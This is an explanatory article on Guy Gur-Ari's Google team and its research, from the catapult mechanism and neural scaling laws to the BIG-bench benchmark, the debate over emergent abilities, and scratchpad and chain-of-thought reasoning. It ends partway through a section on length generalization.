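# Guy Gur-Ari and Google's Blueshift team: from the physics of deep learning to reasoning in language models

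## Physicists study how neural networks learn, 2018 to 2020

Guy Gur-Ari is a theoretical physicist who moved into machine learning and led a research team at Google. The team first studied how neural networks learn, then how language models reason. Gur-Ari later co-founded Augment, which makes AI coding assistants. The company's biography of him lists a doctorate in theoretical physics from the Weizmann Institute of Science. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function gives useful outputs on a set of examples.

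### A team of physicists at Google

In an interview on the Modern CTO podcast, *Revolutionizing AI as a Physicist with Guy Gur-Ari, Co-Founder at Augment*, Gur-Ari described how he changed fields. He did his doctorate in string theory but began to lose interest in it during a postdoctoral position at Stanford. He guessed that the theory was hundreds of years ahead of experiment, because the energies needed to test it are out of reach. Machine learning looked to him like a scientific revolution. In high school he had read about small neural networks and doubted that one would ever tell a cat from a dog, but by the time he was at Stanford, networks did this routinely.

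He and a few colleagues from physics then proposed that Google start a team for "opening the black box of machine learning models". Anyone with access to a trained network can read its parameters, but still not know why the network works. The team would do basic research on that problem, using calculation methods from theoretical physics. By Gur-Ari's account, it began with three people, grew to about ten under his lead, and ran two or three projects at a time. In a January 2025 interview, AI Native Dev's *RAG beats Fine-Tuning in learning your code base*, he said he had joined Google about six years earlier, which would be around the start of 2019.

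Ethan Dyer, Aitor Lewkowycz and Vinay Ramasesh appear repeatedly as co-authors on the Google papers closest to this programme. Those papers list their affiliation simply as "Google", and several also have co-authors from Google Brain, a separate research group, so credit for each result belongs to its named authors.

Patel, in *Adam Brown*, introduces Brown, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, as "a founder and lead" of Blueshift, a Google DeepMind team that works on mathematics and reasoning. Gur-Ari, however, says that he led the team he had helped to propose. They may be describing the same team at different times. Behnam Neyshabur's name also comes up. He wrote papers on reasoning with Gur-Ari in 2022, and his Google Research staff profile, *Behnam Neyshabur*, lists him as a senior staff research scientist but mentions no team that he led.

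### Loss, gradient descent and curvature

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the right answers on the training examples. One common choice is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

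new θ = θ − η × (slope of the loss at θ)

Here θ is a parameter and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

How large η can be depends on the loss's curvature, or how sharply it bends. The one-parameter loss L = λθ²/2 is a parabola with curvature λ. Its slope at θ is λθ, so one step turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. If ηλ is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the bottom. If ηλ is 1.5, each step overshoots to the other side but still halves the distance. If ηλ is 3, each step overshoots and doubles the distance. Gradient descent on a parabola therefore converges only when ηλ is below 2.

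A real network has many parameters, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian is a table of all the second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of parameters, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. The direction with the largest curvature limits how high the learning rate can be.

### The catapult mechanism

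By this rule, a learning rate above 2/λ should make training fail, yet practitioners often got their best results with rates that large. The theory of the time could not explain this. It described networks in the limit of infinite width, where width is the number of units in a layer. In that limit the curvature stays at its initial value throughout training, so the parabola's rule holds exactly. Dyer and Gur-Ari had already used Feynman diagrams, a tool from particle physics, to calculate corrections for finite width in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, but small corrections were not enough to explain training at large learning rates. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), with Gur-Ari as corresponding author, found a model simple enough to solve in which training still works at these rates.

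The model has two layers of parameters, u and v, each a list of n numbers. There is one training example, with input 1 and target output 0. The output is f = u·v/√n and the loss is f²/2. Gradient descent changes both lists at once:

u → u − ηfv/√n  and  v → v − ηfu/√n

The curvature in this model is λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n. Multiplying out the new u and v gives the new output and the new curvature with no approximation:

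f → f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

The first equation is the parabola's rule with one extra term. In the second, the curvature also changes, and the sign of ηλ − 4 determines whether it increases or decreases. At the start, f is about 1 and n is large, so every term containing f²/n is tiny. The behavior after that depends on ηλ.

When ηλ is below 2, the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so f shrinks towards zero. The f²/n terms stay negligible, so λ hardly changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase. For example, with n = 100, λ = 3 and η = 0.5, the first step multiplies f by about −0.5 and lowers λ only from 3 to 2.99.

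When ηλ is between 2 and 4, f grows at each step and flips its sign. On a parabola this would go on for ever. Here the growth of f makes f²/n large, after a number of steps that rises only with the logarithm of n, and because ηλ − 4 is negative the curvature then drops steeply. Once λ is below 2/η the parabola's rule favours convergence again, and f falls to zero. This is the catapult phase. A run with n = 100, η = 1 and starting values λ = 3 and f = 1 goes as follows:

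| Step | Output f | Curvature λ | Loss f²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The loss rises about eightyfold in four steps and then collapses. At step 4 the curvature is still above 2, so under the parabola's rule alone the loss would keep growing. The extra term η²f²/n, by now 0.83, makes f shrink instead. That term fades as f shrinks, so the run can settle at zero only if λ has also fallen. It ends at a minimum where λ is just under 0.2, far flatter than where it began.

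When ηλ is above 4, the bracket ηλ − 4 is positive, so a growing f increases the curvature. The higher curvature makes f grow faster, and training diverges. With η = 1.5 in the same example, f grows from 1 to about 11 in two steps, while λ rises from 3 to 3.1.

Lewkowycz and colleagues compared these transitions with phase transitions in physics, such as those in water or magnets as the temperature changes. They then tested the thresholds on networks their proofs did not cover. One had three hidden layers and was trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Another, a much deeper Wide ResNet, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the learning rate η was below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start, the curvature stayed constant early in training. Above that threshold, the loss jumped and came back down within ten steps, and the curvature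 fell below 2/η. The predicted upper limit of 4/λ₀ was too low for networks built with the ReLU, the most common type of unit. These kept training up to about 12/λ₀, and the researchers had no derivation for that number.

It is less certain whether the flatter minimum also makes a better network. When every network trained for the same number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from the catapult phase. That comparison favours large learning rates, because tiny steps barely move a network from its starting point. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore also compared networks while holding the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps constant. The Wide ResNet still did best in the catapult phase, provided that they lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. A smaller convolutional network did equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy showed no relation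 to curvature. All the experiments used the mean squared error, and the researchers left open how far the results extend to the loss that most classifiers use, or to gradient descent with momentum.

Later theorists have treated the catapult mechanism as part of a broader account of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a regularity known since 2021 as the edge of stability. In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpest curvature of a typical network's loss rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. The review describes the catapult as an early demonstration that a non-parabolic loss can stop training from diverging. In a more general account from 2022, the oscillations along the sharpest direction themselves push the network towards flatter regions. Theorists still have no quantitative explanation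 for why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

### How many directions training uses

Before he joined Google, Gur-Ari had studied a related question about the Hessian. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, built on others' finding that when a network sorts inputs into k classes, about k eigenvalues of the Hessian are large and the rest are close to zero. They measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the k directions with large eigenvalues. In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, there were ten such directions out of about 90,000. The share started small and rose quickly to nearly 1. As a group, the ten directions also stayed roughly the same after the first hundred or so steps, while the next ten kept changing. The pattern held for convolutional networks, for a ResNet and, in a weaker form, for data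 with random labels. Two large eigenvalues remained when the researchers relabelled the digits as odd or even, so the number of large eigenvalues depends on the classification task rather than the images.

From this they suggested that learning may happen mostly within a tiny, slowly changing subspace. They reasoned that, to first order, a training step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so the part of the gradient that holds nearly all the length should account for nearly all of the decrease. They noted that updating with that part alone could change the later course of training, and left the test for future study.

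The edge of stability gives a reason to doubt that the sharpest directions are the ones that matter for learning, though not that the gradient lies mostly along them. Along a direction with curvature λ and slope g, one step changes a quadratic loss by −ηg²(1 − ηλ/2). At ηλ = 2 this change is zero, because the step crosses the minimum and lands at the same loss on the other side. A gradient can therefore point mostly along the sharpest directions while the lasting progress comes from its small component in other directions. Researchers still use descent within a subspace, and *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) cites the 2018 paper, but its method draws subspaces at random and so does not test whether the sharp directions are the ones that matter.

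### Why the loss falls with scale

A third line of work concerned scale, meaning the number of parameters in a network and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Several groups had observed that the test loss, measured on examples held back from training, decreases with scale according to a power law. For example, if D is the number of training examples, the loss is proportional to D^(−α), where a larger α means that the loss falls faster as D grows. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues proposed a reason for this pattern in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Gur-Ari, Lewkowycz and Ramasesh were not authors, but the acknowledgements thank all three for discussions.

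The theory distinguishes two situations. In the first, which Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited scaling, one resource is fixed and the other grows without limit. The loss approaches a floor, and the gap to the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/D, or to 1/width when the network grows. The exponent is 1 whatever the data, because it comes only from random variation averaging out. In the second, called resolution-limited scaling, one resource is so plentiful that only the other limits the network's performance. This is closer to how people train networks in practice, and the exponent depends on the data.

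Suppose the examples lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs. The network is trained on the answers at D points scattered over this surface and has to fill in between them. The distance from a new input to the nearest training point is proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data. If the network fits the surface with nearly straight pieces, the squared error grows as the fourth power of the distance, so the loss scales as D^(−4/d). For d = 20, that is D^(−0.2), and halving the loss takes 32 times as many examples.

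To test this, Bahri and colleagues had one network label artificial data whose dimension d they could set, and trained other networks to imitate it. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d. The relation was less clear on standard image collections, where researchers can only estimate the dimension. Two other experiments fit the idea that the shape of the inputs matters most. Merging the 100 classes of an image set into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly.

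*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) revises this scheme, arguing that the two kinds of scaling always occur together rather than in separate regimes, with a resolution-limited exponent for the scarce resource and a variance-limited exponent for the plentiful one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three competing explanations for resolution-limited scaling. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) bases its experiments on the variance-limited case and says it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models. As of 2026, Simon and colleagues list the dimension of the data as one of several candidate explanations, and judge that no theory can yet reliably predict a realistic network's exponent.

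### GPT-3 and the turn to language models

Most of this early work used image classifiers, and each question required training new networks. For example, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks of three designs on one set of image classes and then on a second. Accuracy on the first set dropped. To find which layers were responsible, they reset blocks of layers to their values from before the second round of training. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the old accuracy, while resetting those nearest the input restored far less. Forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks did not interfere because they used different internal features, and very similar tasks required nearly the same answers.

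In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It can write by adding one predicted token after another. The usual way to apply a trained network to a new task had been fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that task and so changing its parameters. GPT-3 made few-shot prompting a practical alternative. In few-shot prompting, the user types a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. For example, to see whether a model can add three-digit numbers, a researcher writes out three finished sums and the start of a fourth.

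Gur-Ari told Modern CTO that this came roughly two years after the team started and was "a revelation" because it sped up research. The team no longer had to train full models from scratch to run an experiment; it could ask an existing model a question, look at the answer and ask another. He told AI Native Dev that few-shot prompting "really cut down on the amount of time" one had to spend with a model to get something out of it. He and the team moved their work to language models, first evaluating them and then also helping to train Google's own.

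Researchers could use a power law to predict how far the average loss would fall as a model grew, but not which tasks the larger model would be able to do. Bahri and colleagues pointed to GPT-3's few-shot learning as an example of behaviour that emerges at a new scale and does not simply extend an existing trend. To find out what else might emerge this way, researchers needed a broad set of tasks and models of many sizes, which the BIG-bench benchmark was meant to provide.

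## BIG-bench tests what language models can do, 2020 to 2022

### An open call for tasks

Gur-Ari calls BIG-bench the team's first project with language models. After GPT-3, new models were quickly solving the existing benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare models. Gur-Ari told Modern CTO that the team wanted a crowdsourced benchmark that would show the limits of these models, in reasoning and in other respects. Ethan Dyer helped to organise it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), he and others at Google Research expected in 2020 that language models would have transformative effects, but did not know what they would be. The full name, Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, alludes to Alan Turing's "imitation game", a test of whether a computer's answers can pass for a person's.

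The organisers of the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* at ICLR 2021, a machine learning conference, asked for BIG-bench tasks instead of papers. Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their own models, which ranged from tens of thousands of parameters to hundreds of billions, so researchers who could not afford to train a large model could still help to test one. From the start, the organisers planned to report how performance on different types of task changed with model size.

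They selected tasks by ten criteria. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three of them. A task had to make sense to humans, be beyond what current models could solve, and require more than memorising the internet. The resulting paper, "Beyond the Imitation Game", appeared in June 2022 with 204 tasks and 444 authors from 132 institutions, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). The tasks ranged from linguistics and common sense to chess, programming and a mock courtroom trial. Some were lists of questions with target answers. Others were Python programs that queried a model and evaluated the text it produced or the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

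Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, reprint the BIG-bench author list, which has hundreds of names, including Gur-Ari, Dyer, Lewkowycz, Ramasesh and Neyshabur. The team helped to start the benchmark and built it with many outside collaborators.

The largest set of results came from BIG-G, a family of Google models with 2 million to 137 billion parameters, based on LaMDA, an earlier Google model. The organisers also tested a sparse version of BIG-G, which uses only part of its network for each token, OpenAI's GPT-3 (125 million to 175 billion parameters) and Google's PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). They gave the models either a few examples in the prompt or none, and did not fine-tune them.

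### How the models scored

Human raters attempted the same tasks and could search the internet. No model of any size beat the best rater on any task, but Suzgun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* that the best model beat the average rater on 65% of tasks. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, where guessing gives 25%, the best model scored about 76%, the average rater 61% and the best rater 100%. The average on such a specialised subject depends heavily on how many raters happen to know it, so beating it is a modest achievement.

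Overall performance improved slowly with model size. BIG-G's average on multiple-choice tasks with three examples in the prompt rose from nearly 33% at a few million parameters to around 42% at more than a hundred billion. Larger models were also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to their answers were closer to how often those answers were right.

Social bias tended to increase with scale when the context was broad or ambiguous, and could decrease when it was narrow and clear, according to Synced's summary of the findings. An ambiguous question might, for example, name two people and ask which of them stole something, without giving any evidence. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores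 changed with model size and found only five that got worse, four of which measure social bias. They placed a second version of one of these four, BBQ Lite, among the tasks that improve smoothly, so the direction of a trend can depend on how researchers set up and score the questions. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that a model became less biased when researchers simply told it not to rely on stereotypes.

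### Steady improvement and breakthroughs

The BIG-bench authors used two measures to describe how a task's score changes with model size. Linearity is the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale. Breakthroughness is the extent to which a model can do a task only once it has passed a critical size. They calculated the second as follows:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes from each model size to the next)

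The result is negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. Suppose six models of increasing size score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Every change is 10, so breakthroughness is 50/10 = 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 instead, the total rise is the same, but the median change is 1, so breakthroughness is 50. The one large jump doesn't raise the median, so a long flat stretch before the jump gives a high value.

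One task with high linearity is qa_wikidata, in which a model completes simple statements of fact. One with high breakthroughness is modified_arithmetic, in which the model must work out from examples how arithmetic has been altered, such as by adding 1 to every sum. On ordinary three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 similarly scored near zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion.

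How common such jumps are depends on the definition. The BIG-bench researchers found breakthroughs on about 5% of tasks. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and two of them judged each task by eye:

| Pattern as models grow | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
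| Other, including too noisy to judge | 40 |

By this count 67 tasks, about a third, were emergent, and 42 of them rose above chance only with PaLM. No type of task stood out clearly. Relatively few arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although some of the first reported examples came from arithmetic.

Whether a model could do a task depended on more than its size. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. The way a task was posed could also make a sudden jump in accuracy disappear. In emoji_movie, a model has to name a film from a row of emojis. When Dyer and his colleagues offered a choice of titles instead of asking for a free answer, accuracy rose more gradually with size.

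### Does the scoring create the jumps?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth fall of the loss with scale. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of credit is p^L. That assumption is not strictly true, but it gives curves that look like the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens:

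| Chance that each token is right | Exact matches | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer but hardly changes the exact-match score, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises the score from 35% to 90%. Small test sets make the contrast look sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

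Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers instead, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also found that two of BIG-bench's 39 scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had labelled. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

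The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because BIG-bench tasks rarely use any scoring method other than these two. When Ye and colleagues filtered the benchmark's records, they found that the two methods and one other covered 93% of the records they had at that stage. A comparison that keeps the task and the models fixed is more convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

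Wei and colleagues had shown part of this a year earlier. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even at model sizes where the score was still near chance, which confirmed a finding in the BIG-bench paper. But they also found evidence that the jumps were not purely an effect of scoring. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. In another comparison of three such tasks, scores that give partial credit also jumped.

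Later experiments also found jumps under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers tracked models' performance on two broad multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, and the turning point remained when they scored the models by Brier score or by the probability of the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition from many random starting points and tested them on longer problems than those in training. The results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see a jump where only the odds of success have changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*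 (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, but these include word length and vocabulary, so they are less direct evidence about abilities.

In part of their analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps with the breakthrough formula. With few model sizes, this formula can also miss a jump that follows a gradual rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last step is plainly a jump, but the formula gives only 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

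Other critics questioned how much the objection matters in practice. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that it does not explain which scores will jump or when, so the jumps remain unpredictable. Jason Wei has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. A bookkeeper cannot use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so the change from 0.1% to 90% exact matches matters to anyone who needs the answer. Schaeffer does not dispute that larger models perform better, as he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

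Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in the score does not necessarily mean an equally abrupt change in the model. Their argument is strongest for long answers with all-or-nothing scoring, and it does not establish that every ability improves smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears with a different metric, prompt and subset of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. In the emoji task, the jump does not hold up when the prompt changes.

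### Predicting scores

The BIG-bench paper is subtitled "Quantifying and Extrapolating the Capabilities of Language Models", and Ye and colleagues studied how predictable its results were. They collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families on 313 tasks and subtasks. They then trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt. When they held out results at random, the typical error was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predictions explained more than 95% of the variance.

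That test is easy because the network's training data often included the same model's result on the same task with one more or one fewer example. When Ye and colleagues held out every result for certain combinations of model family and task, the figure fell to 86%. In the easy test, emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the rest, at 94% against 95%. The task modified_arithmetic was among the five most predictable, probably because the training data included the same jump in other models. In the harder tests, the network also predicted some jumps that did not happen.

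Predicting the scores of larger models is closer to BIG-bench's purpose, but the method did much worse at this than at filling gaps between known results. In separate tests, Ye and colleagues removed the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and the largest PaLM model and tried to predict them from the remaining results. They concluded that this "remains challenging", whereas predicting the effect of an extra example in the prompt worked well.

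Newer work suggests how far ahead such forecasts can reach. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used eight sizes of a model family called Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with saved copies from different points in training. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and fitted this curve:

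−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α

Here C is the computation used in training, and E, A and α are constants that they estimated from models trained with less computation. The pass rate is the chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts. For one attempt or a hundred, the curve reliably predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most computation if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth as much. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the estimated constants became unreliable.

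They also tried to predict the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution, a continuous measure of the kind that critics of emergence favour. The constants in that relation were already stable when the researchers fitted it to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the predictions were no more accurate overall. Forecasting with the relation also requires knowing what probability the future model will give to those solutions.

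### Harder versions of BIG-bench

Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, they wanted to know whether the tasks were beyond the models' abilities or only seemed so because of poor prompting. PaLM beat the average rater on some of the tasks when given chain-of-thought prompts, which lead a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, so the original scores had understated what existing models could do.

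BIG-Bench Hard became a common shortcut for evaluating new models, but it is not a good sample of the full benchmark. Ye and colleagues found eight subtasks that predicted a new model family's remaining BIG-bench scores as well as BIG-Bench Hard's 24 did. Newer models also score much higher on BIG-Bench Hard. In March 2026 the best accuracy listed by Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, was 91.1%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

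In 2025 Google DeepMind released *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, which replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one. Its developers argued that most reasoning benchmarks focused on mathematics and programming, and that researchers still needed a test of broader reasoning.

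## Scratchpads let models write out their steps, 2021 to 2022

### Why a long calculation may not fit into one answer

Gur-Ari told Modern CTO that after BIG-bench, the team started working hard on improving how models reason. One early result was the scratchpad, a stretch of text in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea. Maxwell Nye was an MIT student visiting Google. The paper lists Anders Andreassen, Gur-Ari and Lewkowycz under "Blueshift Team" and the other Google authors under Google Brain.

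Language models of the time could write simple programs but could not reliably predict what those programs would output. GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Nye and colleagues attributed these failures partly to how people were using the Transformer, the network design behind these models. A Transformer produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use more computation on a token when the problem is harder. If the model has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit into a few passes.

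Addition makes the difficulty worse. A model writes from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 29 + 57, the first digit of the answer is 8 rather than 7 only because the units column produces a carry. To answer directly, a model must account for that carry before it has written anything. With a scratchpad, it works through the sum as people learn to at school:

| Text of the scratchpad | Meaning |
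|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with a carry of 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 0 8 6 | No columns are left, so the last carry goes in front |
| 8 6 | The final answer |

Each line requires only one small sum. Everything the model has written becomes part of its input, so it can look up the carry instead of keeping it in its internal activity. Longer problems get more lines and therefore more computation. Nye and colleagues also expected small errors to build up less, because a written digit is exactly 6 or 7 rather than a value in between. They used the scratchpads to see where a calculation had gone wrong.

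### Addition, polynomials and programs

For the addition experiment, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. They trained some to give only the answer and others to write the scratchpad first. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads solved the task, while even the largest model without one failed. On numbers with nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models with scratchpads improved steadily with size, but those without them failed completely.

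The scratchpad models' training data also contained more information, since every example included the steps. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers further trained one of these models to answer directly. It did no better than a model trained without scratchpads. The benefit therefore seems to come from writing the steps while solving the problem.

In the second task, the model had to evaluate a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad lists the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. The third task was to predict the output of a Python program. Here the scratchpad is a trace that records each line as it runs and the values of all variables afterwards. The researchers tested this on simple artificial programs and on programs people had written to solve short coding problems.

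| Task | Model and method | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 137 billion parameters, few-shot | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | 8 billion, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Artificial programs | 137 billion, few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
| Artificial programs | 137 billion, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written programs | 137 billion, fine-tuned on 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
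| Human-written programs | The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The few-shot score of 26.5% depends on a lenient marking rule. The model kept using the wrong name for the final variable, and under the original rule it would have scored about zero.

On human-written programs, the scratchpad at first halved the accuracy, probably because a few hundred problems were not enough to teach the model the trace format. The researchers then had the model write more programs, ran them to get correct traces, and trained it on those. After further training on millions of single lines of code and about 670,000 traces of programs submitted to coding websites, the scratchpad model predicted the right output on all three test inputs for 26.6% of the problems. The researchers did not train the answer-only model on this last batch of data, so the fairest comparison is between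 the 17.3% that the scratchpad model scored without it and the answer-only model's 5.1%, or the 10.3% that the answer-only model scored with less data. They also tested only problems whose traces fitted into 512 tokens, which excluded more than half of the 500 test problems.

### From scratchpads to chain of thought

To use scratchpads, researchers had to choose a format for each task and, in most of these experiments, train the model to use it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models needed neither a task-specific format nor this training. The researchers, from Google Brain, wrote eight word problems with solutions in ordinary language and put them in the prompt before a new question. One solution reads, in part, "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 tennis balls". The model then wrote out similar steps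 for the new question. Nye and colleagues had already obtained some few-shot results on polynomials and code. Wei and colleagues extended the method to word problems and common-sense questions, without any fine-tuning.

With these eight examples, PaLM's largest version set a new record on the GSM8K word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. Anyone with access to a large model could now try step-by-step reasoning on a new kind of task by writing a few examples, without collecting thousands of worked solutions. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

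Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help. To check whether extra computation was enough, they had a model write a row of dots before its answer, as many as there are characters in the equation it needs. This did not improve its results, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. These findings qualify the explanation in *Show Your Work*. More passes through the network allow a longer calculation, but the text the model writes during those passes also matters.

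The 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes a scratchpad as working memory that stores results for later steps to reuse, and a chain of thought as a simpler sequence of steps. It points out that neither method checks whether each step is valid.

As a next step, Nye and colleagues proposed in 2021 using reinforcement learning to teach models to use a scratchpad without worked examples. This method rewards a model for correct answers and leaves it to find steps that lead to them. The team also suggested giving larger rewards for shorter scratchpads. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before they reply. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) credits such models with many of the latest breakthroughs in performance.

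### Problems longer than the examples

Someone who understands long addition can add numbers of any length. A model has a similar ability, called length generalization, if it can solve longer problems than those in its training data or prompt. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this ability on two tasks in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. Nine of the paper's ten authors, including Gur-Ari, Dyer, Lewkowycz, Ramasesh and Neyshabur, list Blueshift as their affiliation.

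One task was parity, in which the model decides whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The string 0 1 1 0 1 has three, so the answer is odd. The other was variable assignment, in which the model reads a short program that sets variables to true or false, then gives the value of the last variable. Both tasks have a simple solution that works at any length, which is to go through the input in order and keep track of the current state.

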